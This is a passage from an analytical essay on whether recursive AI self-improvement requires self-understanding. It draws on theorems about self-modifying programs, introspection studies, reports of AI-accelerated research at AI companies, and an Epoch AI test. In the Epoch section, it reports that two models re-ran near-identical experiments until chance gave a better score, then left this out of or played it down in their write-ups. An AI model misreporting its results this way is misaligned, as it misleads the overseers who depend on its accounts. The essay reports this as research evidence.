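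Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to a rule with three stages. The program simulates a piece of code for a limited number of steps, scores the result, and writes an altered version of the code. (Without the limit, the simulation might never end.) By Kleene's theorem, some program does all this to its own code. Its output can be another program of the same kind, which repeats the process. They prove several things about such programs:

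- Starting from one of them, a finite series of changes can reach any possible program, including programs with a different method of making changes.
- Any finite, self-contained program that can direct changes to every part of itself must include a description of its whole working body and a way to read that description.
- No general procedure can decide for every change whether it is an improvement.
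- With suitable scoring and rewriting stages, these programs are equivalent to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and share its guarantee of optimality.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture, by analogy with von Neumann's machines, that real AI systems get stuck below a threshold of self-modelling and keep improving above it. The theorems don't cover this claim. Zhang and colleagues also say that having the right structure doesn't guarantee better performance.

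The first theorem concerns what a program can reach, not how long it takes. Random bit flips can reach any string of 100 bits, but without feedback on partial progress the search would take trillions of years. The second theorem applies only to self-contained programs. A language model in a company's data centre isn't self-contained, because the file system stores its description and separate software trains it. A system can also become much better without being able to change every part of itself.

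"Introspection" in these theorems means much less than self-understanding. A program introspects if it runs a copy of its own code for a while and uses the result to choose a change. Zhang and colleagues note that the scoring and rewriting stages could be a genetic algorithm. A program that mutates its own code, tests the mutants in simulation and keeps the best would therefore count as introspecting, even though nothing in it explains why a change works. Von Neumann's copier also duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it. Bacteria reproduce and evolve without understanding anything, so they are above his complexity threshold.

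The mathematics therefore supports the claim that self-improvement requires access to a complete description of the system, which an evolved AI already has because its genotype is stored on the computer that produced it. The theorem about undecidable improvements even weakens premise 3, because if no procedure can predict the effect of every change, a self-improving system has to rely on partial predictions and tests.

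### How well language models know themselves

Zhang and colleagues judge from the evidence so far that today's language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. Models can estimate fairly well whether they will answer a question correctly. Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found features inside a model that distinguish people and things it can recall facts about from those it can't, and changing these features altered how often the model made up facts.

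The evidence is mixed on whether a model has any information about itself that an outsider couldn't learn. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour. Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on judgements about language and found no such advantage.

Zhang and colleagues also give structural reasons for the gap. A model's weights take up far more space than the text it can process at once. Even at one word fragment per weight, 7 billion weights would fill a million-fragment window 7,000 times. They add that weights are numbers rather than symbols, so a model's description of itself would be approximate, and the errors would build up as the model made further changes.

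Neither problem is fundamental. A model that can use a computer can write a program to analyse the file that stores its weights instead of reading them as text, just as a geneticist uses software to search a genome. The weights are finite strings of bits, so the computer can copy them exactly. Deployed models generally lack permission to open and change the file, but their developers could grant it.

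Poor feedback is a simpler explanation for why self-improvement loops tend to level off. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement works best where the test is most reliable. It is strongest with formal checkers, such as those for mathematical proofs, and weakest when a model judges its own work. A proof checker gives a model no information about its own weights, so if it can still keep a loop improving, poor feedback was probably holding that loop back more than poor self-understanding.

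### Improving models that nobody can read

AI companies provide a much larger test. Their researchers can't explain most of what happens inside a large model, and neither can the models, but both now help to build better ones. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague prompt. This is the training-run route, though Luna is weaker than Sol and not its successor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

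Writing more code doesn't necessarily speed up progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. On those figures, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

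The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace plausibly due to AI.

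In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause for the speedup in Anthropic's progress in late 2025. The pace of OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in 2024, a similar increase, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited that change to AI agents, which were not yet good enough. The same training method may have paid off later at Anthropic. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025.

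### What OpenAI's loss record shows about cause

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of a different measure of progress, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

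Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these data for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that the models typically give to the correct next piece of text had been rising by about 2 per cent a year and is now rising by about 17 per cent a year.

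A loss record can't show who or what made the models better. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that known events explain most of the jump. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. It then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and used computing power it couldn't exploit before.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measurement's test sample is small, and reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out.

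Pretraining loss also misses a large part of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. AI assistance could therefore have sped up reinforcement learning without affecting the loss record.

The acceleration is evidence against Premise 3, whether it was caused largely by AI systems or by people. Neither could read the systems' weights, so the systems improved quickly without anyone understanding them in detail.

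But the developers could predict some results of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, says that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. They can do this without knowing what any particular weight will do. Some ability to predict the training process as a whole therefore does seem to matter.

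### Where AI researchers still fall short

Models already contribute a lot to AI research, but they don't yet do all of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether a model can invent a new training method. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to beat a strong existing method. It compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

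On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15 per cent after Epoch accounted for the method slowing down training and removed the effect of repeated runs. The other model, Claude Fable 5, produced a method that did not improve performance.

Sol and Fable 5 had both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Both had noted in their working that this would inflate the results, but Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several experiments with poor results.

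This is good evidence that AI could not yet run the whole research process, at least on this one task, but not that it failed for lack of self-understanding. The people who invented the method couldn't read a model's weights either. They were better at finding a promising idea and making it work, and they presumably did not mistake luck for progress. A model could acquire these ordinary research skills without learning anything about its own weights.

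### Studying a copy

An evolved AI with good research skills could also acquire the understanding it lacks. It could study itself as a biologist studies an animal, by recording what happens inside, disabling parts and comparing the results. This could work even if it couldn't introspect. It could experiment on a frozen copy of itself, so it wouldn't have to keep track of itself while it was changing.

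Unlike a biologist, an AI system studying itself could start every experiment from an exact copy of its subject, which makes small effects much easier to detect. Suppose an edit raises the system's success rate from 50 to 51 per cent. If the original and the edited copy answer separate sets of questions, each must answer about 20,000 before the difference clearly exceeds chance. If both answer the same questions with the same random numbers, and the edit turns 1.5 per cent of the answers from wrong to right and 0.5 per cent from right to wrong, about 800 questions are enough.

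Copies also allow many experiments at once. Testing a billion connections one at a time, at a second each, would take 32 years, while 10,000 copies could do it in 28 hours. But testing every pair of connections would take those copies about 1.6 million years, so the system would soon need ideas about which combinations to try.

An evolved AI would learn how it works more quickly if its design were orderly. If one unit out of a million is responsible for an ability, the AI can find it in about 20 tests by disabling half of the remaining candidates each time. This method fails when many parts contribute to the ability or can replace one another, as seemed to be the case in one corner of Thompson's evolved circuit. To help an evolved AI study itself, a designer could penalise connections during evolution, which tends to separate a network into modules.

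The system could store its findings in an explicit model of itself, similar to the "self-card" Zhang and colleagues discuss, on which a system records its abilities and typical failures. They warn that any such summary leaves things out, so changes based on it could do harm in the areas it doesn't cover. Each major change could also make some findings outdated. And a system that mistook lucky results for discoveries, as the models in Epoch's test did, would end up with a false picture of itself, so it would need tests that it couldn't influence.

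Nobody has yet shown that a large evolved network can work out its own design in this way.

### What is left of the premise

Premise 3 is too strong. A system doesn't need to understand its own weights to rewrite the code around them or to train a better successor. If its tests are quick and reliable, it may need to understand very little.

When each test is slow or expensive, fast self-improvement does require some way to predict which changes are worth testing. The predictions can be rough, they can be about training rather than the system's own workings, and the system can learn to make them through experiments. This would constrain an evolved AI. If producing it took a year on the world's largest data centre, it couldn't practically repeat the whole search to test every idea. It would have to learn from smaller searches, or start from a copy of itself and train that further.

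The premise that self-improvement requires self-understanding is still plausible for changes whose most important effects, such as a shift in the system's goals, don't show up in tests.
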